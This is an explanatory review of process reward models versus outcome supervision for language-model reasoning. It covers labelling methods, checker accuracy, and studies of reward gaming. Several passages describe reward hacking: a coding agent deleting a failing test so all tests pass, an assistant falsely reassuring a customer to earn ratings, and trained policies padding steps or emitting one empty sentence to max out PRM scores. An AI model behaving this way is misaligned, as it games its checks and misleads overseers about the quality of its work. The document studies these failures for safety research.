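Step-by-step labels from the large process reward model (PRM) did best, whether there was one labelled solution per problem or 200. The same PRM also produced labels that gave a single verdict on each solution, so the gap between these two kinds of label must come from knowing where the mistake was. Final-answer labels did worst, because they count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues thought such solutions were unusually common in MATH, and they regarded the PRM's single verdict as the more relevant form of outcome supervision.

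The experiments also used questions from recent American school exams and competitions, which the generator could not have seen in training. The reward models chose from 100 solutions to each question.

| Test | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
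| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every test, although on calculus it beat majority voting (taking the most common answer) by only three questions. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, which suggests that some of what it had learned about good solutions to MATH problems didn't carry over to new material.

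DeepMind had found process and outcome supervision about equally accurate, while OpenAI found process supervision clearly more accurate. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels. Their small-scale results suggest that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that process supervision performs better when both have plenty of data. Their explanation seems right, and the results are good evidence that training on step labels produces a better judge of mathematics.

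### "Inherently safer"

Lightman and colleagues also wrote that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it rewards a chain of thought that people endorse instead of using outcomes as a proxy for good behaviour. They reported a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method, so a high one discourages adoption. When the tax is negative, the safer method also performs better, which gives developers a selfish reason to use it.

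The experiments measured only the performance half of this claim. The generator that wrote the solutions was fixed, and Lightman and colleagues say they didn't train it by reinforcement learning. Only the reward models learned from the step labels. A reward model that picks from finished solutions doesn't affect how the generator writes the next one, so the generator could not learn to game it. The program that graded the chosen solutions checked only final answers, so the study didn't measure trace error either. Lightman and colleagues cite Ought's argument for the safety half.

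OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), blurs this distinction. It describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", and lists direct training to produce reasoning that people endorse as an important benefit of the method. That would be true of a model trained against the PRM, but the paper doesn't report training one. The announcement does qualify its claim about the alignment tax, which it calls negative "at least in the math domain".

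The paper provides some indirect evidence of robustness. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions is a weak form of optimisation, because it favours any solution that the reward model overrates. On the easiest problems, the ORM's results got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, which means the larger sets contained more wrong solutions that it overrated. The PRM's results on the same solutions did not get worse.

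Lightman and colleagues published several of the PRM's mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Whatever colour Alice moves, Bob then has two balls of that colour among his six, so the answer is 1/3. The generator counted only one of the two and answered 1/6, and the PRM missed the error. The generator made this mistake by accident, but reinforcement learning would reward a model for making more mistakes that the PRM misses, and later researchers found models exploiting step rewards.

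DeepMind, unlike OpenAI, trained a policy against a PRM. Human raters measured the policy's trace error, which was 3.8%, and they would probably have noticed if it had merely learned to score well on the PRM. This is mildly reassuring, but the training lasted only five rounds, and Uesato and colleagues kept the model from whichever round had the lowest final-answer error. If the policy had begun gaming the PRM in a later round and its answers had got worse, they would have discarded that version.

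### Why trace error is more than accuracy

These studies are still relevant to safety. A right answer reached through faulty reasoning has the same structure as a reward hack, in which a model passes the tests and satisfies the grader without doing the work people wanted. A method that makes such failures rarer in arithmetic is at least aimed at the right kind of problem.

Sounder working also seemed to make it easier to tell which answers to trust. Uesato and colleagues let their systems decline the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident. With the PRM as the reward model, this cut final-answer error about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, for the model that had imitated human solutions. The reduction was about threefold for the model trained on final answers. They suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when the steps are reliable, though they didn't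 test this explanation. A system that can decline the problems it is likely to get wrong is safer to rely on, in a fairly ordinary sense.

A model with low trace error can write sound arguments for its correct answers, but it may still have other reasons for giving them.

Much newer models still sometimes reach right answers through faulty reasoning. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that 66 of 996 correct answers, or 6.6%, came with reasoning that scored very poorly against a list of the steps a solution should contain. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives examples. In one, the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, 73. In another, the model has to find the sum of two numbers. It finds the wrong pair, but the sum is right because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both equal 29.

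### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Such accidents are still exceptions, because a wrong step in a maths problem usually leads to a wrong answer. A model trained on answers alone is therefore under some pressure to reason properly. Uesato and colleagues think this is why the ORM learned to approximate step labels, and they warn that it may not happen in other domains.

Suppose an assistant answers customers' questions about late deliveries and is rewarded according to their ratings. It tells a customer that a parcel will arrive tomorrow, though it doesn't know where the parcel is, and the relieved customer gives it five stars. An ORM trained on these ratings would learn that confident reassurance predicts a high rating, so it would score the false statement highly. A person judging that step would give it a low score. The two kinds of label mostly agree in mathematics, but here they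 conflict, and reinforcement learning against the ORM would make the assistant more dishonest.

Mathematics may therefore understate the value of judging steps. On tasks where bad steps often help a model get good outcomes, outcome-based supervision should do much worse than it did on GSM8K, and human step labels should add more.

Mathematical steps are unusually easy to judge. A labeller can check a line of algebra without knowing much about the world, and two competent labellers will usually agree on a clear slip. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with computer chip design. A developer can score a chip layout by its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision requires detailed expert knowledge. An outcome-trained system might also find good designs that no expert would have approved. The alignment tax could easily be positive in such cases, and Lightman and colleagues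 say that nobody knows how far their results extend beyond mathematics.

### How good are the checkers now?

Researchers still use PRMs in much the same ways. A PRM can choose among finished solutions, as in OpenAI's experiment. It can also steer a search by scoring partial solutions, so that the model extends only the most promising ones, or supply rewards for reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers applications to computer code, robotics and software agents as well as mathematics.

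Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, explain why step scores remain attractive despite the success of training on final answers. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones. If the problem is so hard that every attempt fails, all of them get the same reward and the model learns nothing. A PRM can still score a promising failure higher than a hopeless one. This argument is about capability, and it is the main reason many researchers now give for working on PRMs.

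Gan and colleagues trained their own PRM partly on PRM800K, more than three years after its release. They point out that the dataset has aged in one respect. The labellers stopped at the first mistake, but current models often notice a mistake and correct it a few lines later. Under OpenAI's multiplication rule, a solution can never recover from a bad step, because multiplying by another probability cannot raise the score. Gan and colleagues estimate two numbers for each step instead: the chance α that it breaks reasoning that was sound, and the chance β that it repairs reasoning that was faulty. If p is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

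p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β.

Suppose p is 0.9 and the model writes a step that looks like a serious error, with α at 0.8 and β at 0.1. The probability falls to 0.19. If the next step appears to correct the error, with α at 0.05 and β at 0.7, the probability rises to about 0.75. This approach improved results by an average of 5.6% in search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning compared with a widely used PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team.

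Better scoring rules don't help much if the PRM can't recognise a wrong step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen PRM with 7 billion parameters accepted 95% of correct steps on a standard test but caught only 31% of incorrect ones. Another PRM, GenPRM-7B, caught 74% of incorrect steps but accepted only 52% of correct ones. The paper partly attributes the leniency to the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the labelled steps are correct even though only 14% of the solutions end in the right answer, so a PRM can do fairly well in training by approving most steps.

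Leniency costs more than strictness. Suppose a generator gets 20% of its solutions right, and a simple pass-or-fail judge accepts all of those and also 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, the judge accepts 20 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so a solution picked from the accepted pile is right about 71% of the time. Generating a million solutions would not improve this. In general, if a share p of solutions is right and the judge accepts a share α of the wrong ones, the limit is

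p / (p + (1 − p)α).

A judge that rejects some good solutions but never accepts a bad one has no such ceiling, and only needs more attempts to choose from. Agrawal and colleagues trained a PRM to rank a correct step above a plausible wrong one at the same point in a solution, which reduced the share of wrong steps it accepted from 69% to 47%. That is a large improvement, but a PRM that still accepts nearly half of wrong steps would be a poor safeguard by itself.

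Checkers do worse on difficult mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent more than 500 hours marking 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent competition problems, most of which called for open-ended answers such as proofs. Checkers had to identify the first wrong step or say that there was none. A checker's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so it scores low if it does well on only one kind. For example, a checker that got 95% of the sound solutions right and 31% of the flawed ones would score 47, although the ordinary average is 63.

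Qwen's largest PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older and easier test of the same skill, and 37.3 on the new test. Many of the weaker checkers marked almost every step as correct. GPT-5, a general model rather than a PRM, scored 69.7 when Pandit and colleagues used it as a critic. Researchers increasingly use checkers of this kind, which write out an analysis before giving a verdict and can use more computation on a difficult step.

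Finding the first mistake is harder than judging steps in general, even for stronger models. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested this on artificial symbolic problems with seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1 classified steps with 94% accuracy but identified the first invalid step only 83% of the time. For the much older GPT-4o, the figures were 48% and 16%. This matters because the labelling schemes at DeepMind and OpenAI depended on locating the first mistake, and any developer who replaces human labellers with a model needs the model to locate it too.

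Asking a general model to check every step may not be the best way to use it. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge proofs of olympiad-level problems. The average of each model's accuracy on sound proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones ranged from 76.6% for a small Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When told to evaluate strictly step by step, the models rejected many correct proofs, possibly because they missed how a later part of the argument resolved an apparent gap. With more open-ended instructions, some models accepted incomplete proofs after supplying the missing justification themselves.

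*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reported better results from strict checking. General judges that read whole proofs accepted some that stated false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking form, especially in areas where the judges' knowledge was weak. The researchers built an agent that treats each step as unproved until it has worked out the details and traced any outside result the step relies on. It rejected every invalid proof in the test and failed to verify only three of the valid ones. Strictness may have worked better here than in Naik and colleagues' experiments because this agent could keep working on a doubtful step, while their judges had to decide in a single reading. This checking is slow, and a developer would have to pay for it on every solution a model writes during training.

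## Do step rewards computed from final answers still count as process supervision?

Checking every step carefully is expensive, whether a person or a strong model does it. Many researchers therefore compute step labels from the answer key, which they already have. These labels can train useful process reward models (PRMs), but they also bring back the outcome measure that Ought wanted to avoid.

### Labelling a step without reading it

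Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. They estimated that potential in four stages:

1. Cut a solution off just after the step.
2. Have a language model, the *completer*, finish the solution several times.
3. Compare each final answer with the answer key.
4. Score the step by the share of completions that are right.

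Suppose a shop has 4 boxes of 15 pencils and sells 12 pencils, and a model has to work out how many are left. A solution begins "4 × 15 = 60". If 6 of 8 completions from that step reach the right answer, 48, the step scores 0.75. Wang, Li and colleagues also tried a cruder *hard label*, which is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if they all fail. They trained their PRM on hard labels for convenience and found the choice made little difference.

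Nobody has checked whether 4 × 15 is 60. The table shows some ways this can go wrong, using invented completion counts and the face-mask solution from earlier.

| Step | Is it right? | Successful completions | Score | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 15 = 60" | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "4 × 15 = 50" | No | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | No | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
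| A sound opening to a very hard problem | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

After "4 × 15 = 50", the completer usually corrects the error, so the wrong step scores nearly as well as the right one. The face-mask step scores even higher because it already contains the right number, which the completer only has to repeat. The sound opening scores nothing because the completer can't solve the rest of the problem.

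The early results were still encouraging. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand, and hard labels from four completions matched theirs 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more completions, probably because a wrong step then had more chances to lead to a right answer. On 500 MATH problems, using their PRM to choose among 256 candidate solutions gave a correct one 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 39.4% for majority voting. Using the PRM's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while using an ORM's scores raised it to 81.8%.

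The labels cost less than human ones, but producing them still takes compute. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that labeling roughly a million steps took about 23,040 GPU hours.

### Estimating success and judging a step

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared PRMs trained on three kinds of step label: how often completions from the step reached the right answer, a large model's verdict on the step, and human labels from PRM800K. It tested whether each PRM could choose a solution with the right answer from eight candidates and find the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions. The ProcessBench score is a harmonic mean, as on Hard2Verify.

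| Source of the labels | Training samples | Right answer chosen | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A model judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, despite having the least training data, but it was worse at choosing answers than the PRM trained on the larger set of completion labels. The differences in choosing answers are small, and majority voting beat all four PRMs with 66.2%. The reversal still makes sense, because a test that checks only final answers gives a PRM no credit for rejecting a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, and doing so may lower its score if the solution it prefers has a wrong answer.

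Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the correctly answered solutions to GSM8K problems, and in 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on such solutions. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error 3.8% of the time on average, and one trained on human labels did so 38.2% of the time. This is the study's most worrying comparison for safety, because these solutions most resemble reward hacks.

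Zhang and colleagues say the gap arises because completions train a *value model*, which predicts whether a solution will succeed, whereas a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. Researchers call both PRMs, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes in a footnote.

The difference affects how developers should combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which is reasonable if each score is the probability that a step is correct. But if a solution has a 0.75 chance of success after each of three steps, multiplying gives 0.42 when the chance is still 0.75. Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on completions, the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum. That score comes after the model has written its answer, so a PRM used this way works much like an ORM.

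*DuaShepherd* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) separated the two quantities by giving a single network one output for correctness, with labels from a model trained on PRM800K, and another for potential, with labels from a model trained on Math-Shepherd's data. The correctness output scored 59.0 on ProcessBench and the potential output scored 27.2. Multiplying the two outputs raised the score to 65.5, so an estimate of success contains useful information about errors, but it isn't a good substitute for looking at the step.

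A stronger completer doesn't necessarily produce more accurate step labels. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that completers mark correct steps as wrong on problems they find difficult. A more capable completer also marks wrong steps as correct on problems it finds easy, because it fixes the error and still reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels and found agreement of only 61% to 67%. A general model with 32 billion parameters agreed with the human labels slightly less often than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

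Researchers have found several ways to improve the labels:

- Ding and colleagues divide a step's score by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, up to a maximum of 1. If the completer solves the problem half the time from scratch and 40% of the time after the step, the step gets 0.8. With this and other corrections, they trained a PRM on 197,000 samples that beat one trained on PRM800K both at choosing answers and at finding errors.
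- Xie and colleagues have a second model read each successful completion and count it as a failure if it succeeded by correcting the step. This raised agreement with human labels from 61% to 71% for one completer.
- Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if the completions and a judge model place the first error at the same step. A PRM trained on 1.5 million such samples chose right answers 67.6% of the time and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

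Automatic labels can therefore rival human labels for accuracy in mathematics. But two of these three remedies add a model that reads the reasoning, so they return to judging the steps themselves.

### What a learner can recover from outcomes

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) found that, under certain conditions, a learner loses surprisingly little if it sees only the total reward for each attempt and never the reward for each step.

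Suppose a task has two steps. The learner chooses *a* or *b*, then *c* or *d*, and the total reward is the sum of what the two choices are worth. In the data, *a* then *c* earns 0.9, *a* then *d* earns 0.6, and *b* then *c* earns 0.5. Nobody has tried *b* then *d*, but replacing *c* with *d* lowers the reward by 0.3, so *b* then *d* must earn 0.2. The learner can now rank all four combinations, even though it still can't determine how much *a* is worth by itself.

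Jia and colleagues generalise this idea. Their learner fits a reward to every step so that the sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. They prove that for any policy, the error in its predicted average reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

H^(3/2) × √(C log(N/δ) / n).

H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded attempts, N the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data cover the policy. If the policy takes some action in some situation ten times as often as that action appears there in the data, and no other ratio is larger, C is 10.

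The theorem is surprising because C compares single steps. A simpler analysis would compare whole sequences, and that ratio can grow exponentially with their length. Jia and colleagues conclude that, given enough coverage, learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

The theorem assumes that the data are fixed in advance and cover the steps that matter, that the true reward function is among those the learner considers, and that the recorded outcome is the true total reward.

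The coverage assumption is a serious problem for language models. In the small example, choosing *d* after *b* was the same action in the same situation as choosing *d* after *a*. When a language model writes a solution, its situation includes everything it has written so far, so the two choices occur in different situations and the learner can't transfer what it knows. In discussing a related training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering individual steps then amounts to covering whole sequences. C may therefore be enormous, although the theorem still holds.

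The result also doesn't fully carry over to a learner that gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an efficient method for some problems of this kind, but also a two-step problem on which outcome feedback requires exponentially more attempts than step feedback. Step rewards can therefore be useful even when the outcome measure is perfect.

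### Rewarding progress

Jia and colleagues also show how to turn outcomes into step rewards without changing which policy is best. The reward for a step should be its *advantage*, which is how much the step changes the expected outcome. For a policy μ, the advantage of taking action a in situation s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the average total reward that μ receives from s onward, and Q(s, a) is the average if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. In a maths problem with a reward of 1 for a right answer, both are the chance of getting the answer right. A step that raises this chance from 0.5 to 0.75 has an advantage of 0.25.

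Two attempts at a problem that μ solves half the time show why this works. One goes straight to the right answer. The other contains two promising but unnecessary steps, followed by a wrong answer. After each of those steps, μ's chance of success is 0.9.

| Attempt | Sum of chances of success | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer at once | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Two promising steps, then a wrong answer | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.8 | 0.4 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.5 |

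Adding up the chances of success gives the failed attempt the higher total. Adding up the advantages leaves only the final result minus the starting chance of 0.5, because the intermediate terms cancel. More generally, a policy's expected total advantage equals its expected outcome reward minus μ's, which is constant, so any policy that maximises one also maximises the other. Jia and colleagues prove that this does not always hold for Q. In one of their examples, training on Q selects a policy whose expected reward is at least 1/3 below the best policy's, on a scale where the maximum total is 1.

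Math-Shepherd's soft score estimates Q, the chance of success after a given step. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposed instead rewarding each step for how much it changes that chance, measured with a different policy from the one being trained. Search guided by these rewards was over 8% more accurate than search guided by an outcome reward model (ORM), and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

Reinforcement learning researchers have known a closely related result since 1999 under the name *potential-based reward shaping*. *TACO* (2026) applies it to models that use software tools, and explains that the extra reward changes how fast learning happens and which steps get the credit, but not which behaviour is best according to the outcome reward. (This is exact only in theory, because the method has to approximate the chances of success.)

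### When the outcome measure is wrong

A guarantee that step rewards preserve the best policy is a drawback for safety. If a hack earns the most outcome reward, then the hack is the best policy, and the step rewards preserve it.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and gets a reward if all the tests pass. At first, 2 of 8 completions sampled from the agent's current point pass. After the agent reproduces the bug, 3 of 8 pass. It then deletes the failing test, and all 8 pass. Each step's advantage is the increase in the pass rate, which is 0.125 for reproducing the bug and 0.625 for deleting the test, so the deletion gets five times as much credit. A single reward at the end would also have reinforced the deletion, but along with everything else the agent did. Because the step reward singles out the deletion, the agent could learn this hack faster.

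A competent reviewer who read the agent's actions would reject the deletion, regardless of its effect on the test results. Reviewers also make mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit. But a score computed from the tests is based only on their results, while a reviewer can use other information and so doesn't have to repeat the tests' mistakes.

Foresight approval, such as that given by Christiano's Hugh, and completion-based scores both take into account what an action will lead to. The important difference is that an overseer can predict that deleting the test will make the tests pass and still disapprove, because passing the tests wasn't the real goal. A completion-based score can't separate passing the tests from achieving that goal. MONA therefore requires approval that doesn't depend on an action's actual consequences, and Farquhar and colleagues ran a separate experiment on approval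 that does.

By Ought's standard, rewards computed from completions are outcome-based supervision applied to individual steps. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts optimising for how well something works in practice with asking whether it is structurally the right thing to do, and sampling completions optimises for how well a step works. The post also allows for mixtures, such as WebGPT, which it describes as learning search queries that lead to highly rated final answers while the other parts of the system learn from human demonstrations or feedback. Zhang and colleagues' filtered labels are also a mixture, since a step has to satisfy both the answer key and a judge.

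Outcome labels can also produce something closer to a judgement of steps. DeepMind's ORM, for example, gave scores that agreed more with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this deliberately. A model writes out an analysis, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Only that prediction affects its reward, but the step marks can be used as labels. The paper's explanation is that training favours real checking of steps when the model needs it to predict the outcome. In the coding example, the outcome would depend on whether the agent had deleted the test, so the same training could teach the model to mark the deletion as valid.

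### When the outcome measure is right

The best reply is that a reliable outcome measure has few flaws to pass on to the step rewards. If the reward goes only to answers that are actually correct, a developer wants to preserve the best policy, and a wrong step that the model soon corrects does little harm.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic rewards in *Checking the Checkers* and report that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based maths checkers accept are right. When these checkers make a mistake, they usually reject a right answer because of its format. Researchers who want accurate answers to maths problems therefore have good reason to use completion-based labels, and little reason to worry that doing so will teach a model to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

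The reply is weaker if the developer also cares whether the reasoning is valid. Gupta and Joshi note that, if valid reasoning is the aim, a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as wrongly accepted. By that definition, the ProcessBench figures show that checking against even a perfect answer key wrongly accepts many solutions to the hardest problems.

Checks on computer code are less reliable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an attacker found known-wrong patches that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard software benchmark. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined which programs a weak set of tests rewarded during training. A stricter set rejected 8.8% of them, and close to half of those were actually wrong. But this barely hurt the trained model's accuracy on new problems, and the study concludes that the model had received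 these rewards without learning to exploit the weak tests.

A low error rate doesn't rule out mistakes that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi find that such mistakes may ruin learning, while random ones mostly slow it down. In one experiment, a model still reached 72% on a maths test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% without the reversals. In another, a checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

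Hard labels amplify even random mistakes by the checker. Suppose every completion from a hopeless step is wrong, and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers at random. The chance that it accepts at least one of 8 completions is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers, the chance is 57%, and most hopeless steps get the label "correct". The soft score would average only 0.1 in that case, so random mistakes distort it much less. But it gives no protection if the completer has learned to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

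Formal proof makes step labels easy to get without sampling completions. Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, can supply feedback on each step, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses that feedback to train a model to prove theorems. Lean can't check whether the formal statement captures the problem people meant to solve, as Gupta and Joshi point out, so a person still has to. There is also no equivalent of Lean for most of the work people want from AI systems.

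## Can a model game the rewards for its steps?

Outside formal proof, the reward for a step usually comes from a process reward model (PRM), which researchers train to predict labels on a limited collection of solutions. Even if every label is right, the PRM can wrongly score steps in solutions unlike any in the collection. Its score is a proxy for the quality of a step, just as a test result is a proxy for the quality of a program.

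In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues trace the problem to compression. A scorer reduces everything that matters about a piece of work to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Training then pushes the model towards whatever high-scoring work is easiest to produce, and fabricating an argument is usually easier than proving something.

Scoring every step may make gaming worse. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that a single reward at the end is harder to hack, because each extra reward gives the policy something else to exploit. They warn that a model can learn to imitate rigorous reasoning by inserting transition words and logical markers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that if a process reward model rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones,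 the policy may "learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

Using a PRM to choose among finished solutions, as OpenAI did, would not reveal much of this gaming. Suppose a PRM badly overrates one strange kind of solution, which the model writes once in a million attempts. If the PRM is choosing the best of a hundred solutions, the strange kind probably isn't among them. In reinforcement learning, the model may write one, get a high reward and become more likely to write that kind again. After enough updates, it may write mostly solutions of that kind.

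### When the PRM is the only reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They used PRM scores as the only reward and the correct answers only to track accuracy.

They ran the experiment with two PRMs. One, from the developer Skywork, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used its score for the last step. The other, from Alibaba's Qwen team, looks for the first error, so they used the lowest score that any step received.

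With the Skywork PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4%, or roughly one of the exam's 30 problems. The policy wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A PRM that checks for mistakes would not penalize this sentence, because it contains none.

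Despite its low accuracy, the other policy might have learned to reason better without reaching the right answers on problems this hard. To test this, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to the 2025 exam without changing the mathematics. If the Skywork PRM had been rewarding better mathematics, the rewording should have made little difference to the scores it gave.

The average score on these problems was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. Once the solutions were reworded, it dropped to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

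(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%.

When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the scores from a larger Skywork PRM fell by only about 0.02 on average. The trained policy seems to have found phrasings that the PRM overrates.

The 43% is probably a low estimate of how much of the gain came from gaming. Accuracy on the training problems had barely moved, so some of the other 57% probably came from habits that survive rewording, such as making a derivation look complicated.

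Tiwari and colleagues also tested how much the PRMs' scores depended on the question. Changing the numbers in a question, so that the solution no longer matched it, lowered the average score by 0.85 with the Qwen PRM and 0.45 with the larger Skywork PRM. Deleting the question lowered it by only 0.07 and 0.20. Both PRMs penalise a solution that contradicts the question, but they can still give a high score when there is no question for the solution to answer. The researchers also searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked very well against the smallest PRM and much less well, if at all, against the larger ones.

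They conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. This goes too far, since a pure fluency detector would not have caught the changed numbers. But the PRMs missed enough that ordinary reinforcement learning exploited their weaknesses without anyone designing an attack.

The experiment was also close to a worst case. The policy was small and almost never solved the problems, so training had almost no good solutions to reinforce, and gaming the PRM was by far the easiest way to get more reward. The experiment used only two PRMs as rewards, and one was as small as the policy. Bigger models working on easier problems do learn some real mathematics from PRM scores, at least for a while.

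### Why adding up scores rewards padding

*Stop Summation* attributes much of this gaming to adding up the step scores. Adding lets good scores make up for bad ones. It also rewards padding, since a proof with ten correct steps scores higher than one with three, even if three are enough to complete the proof.

Suppose one solution has three useful steps and a PRM gives each of them 0.8. Another has ten steps that are harmless but empty, and each of those also gets 0.8. A third consists of one empty sentence, which gets 0.99 because it can hardly be wrong.

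| Solution | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three useful steps at 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| Ten empty steps at 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| One empty sentence at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Adding up the scores makes padding the best strategy by a wide margin. Taking the minimum removes that advantage, but the ten empty steps still tie with the three useful ones. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to rank solutions, penalises padding. However, the empty sentence scores best under both the product and the minimum, because every useful step carries some risk of a mistake and an empty one carries almost none.

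The method proposed in *Stop Summation*, called PURE, uses the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets credit equal to the worst step's score, and later steps get none. In practice, the researchers approximate this by replacing each score rᵢ with

rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

and then adding up the results as usual. The formula gives most of the weight to low scores, and more so when T is small. With T at 0.1, the value they used, scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 become about 0.005, 0.297 and 0.002. These add up to 0.305, which is close to the minimum.

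They trained three models on about 8,000 maths problems, using a PRM that had learned from OpenAI's human step labels. When they added up the PRM's scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average over five maths tests had dropped from 39.5% at the start to about 30%. When they used the lowest score instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the models improved a lot. The table gives each model's average over the five tests.

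| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| PRM only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Final answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM, plus final answers on 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

PRM scores alone worked about as well as checking final answers, and reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. The mixed-reward model's 53.3% average depends heavily on a single competition, on which it scored 82.5% and the other two models scored 60%. On the remaining four tests, all three models averaged between 45% and 46%. Mixed rewards still gave the best results for the other two starting models, but by smaller margins.

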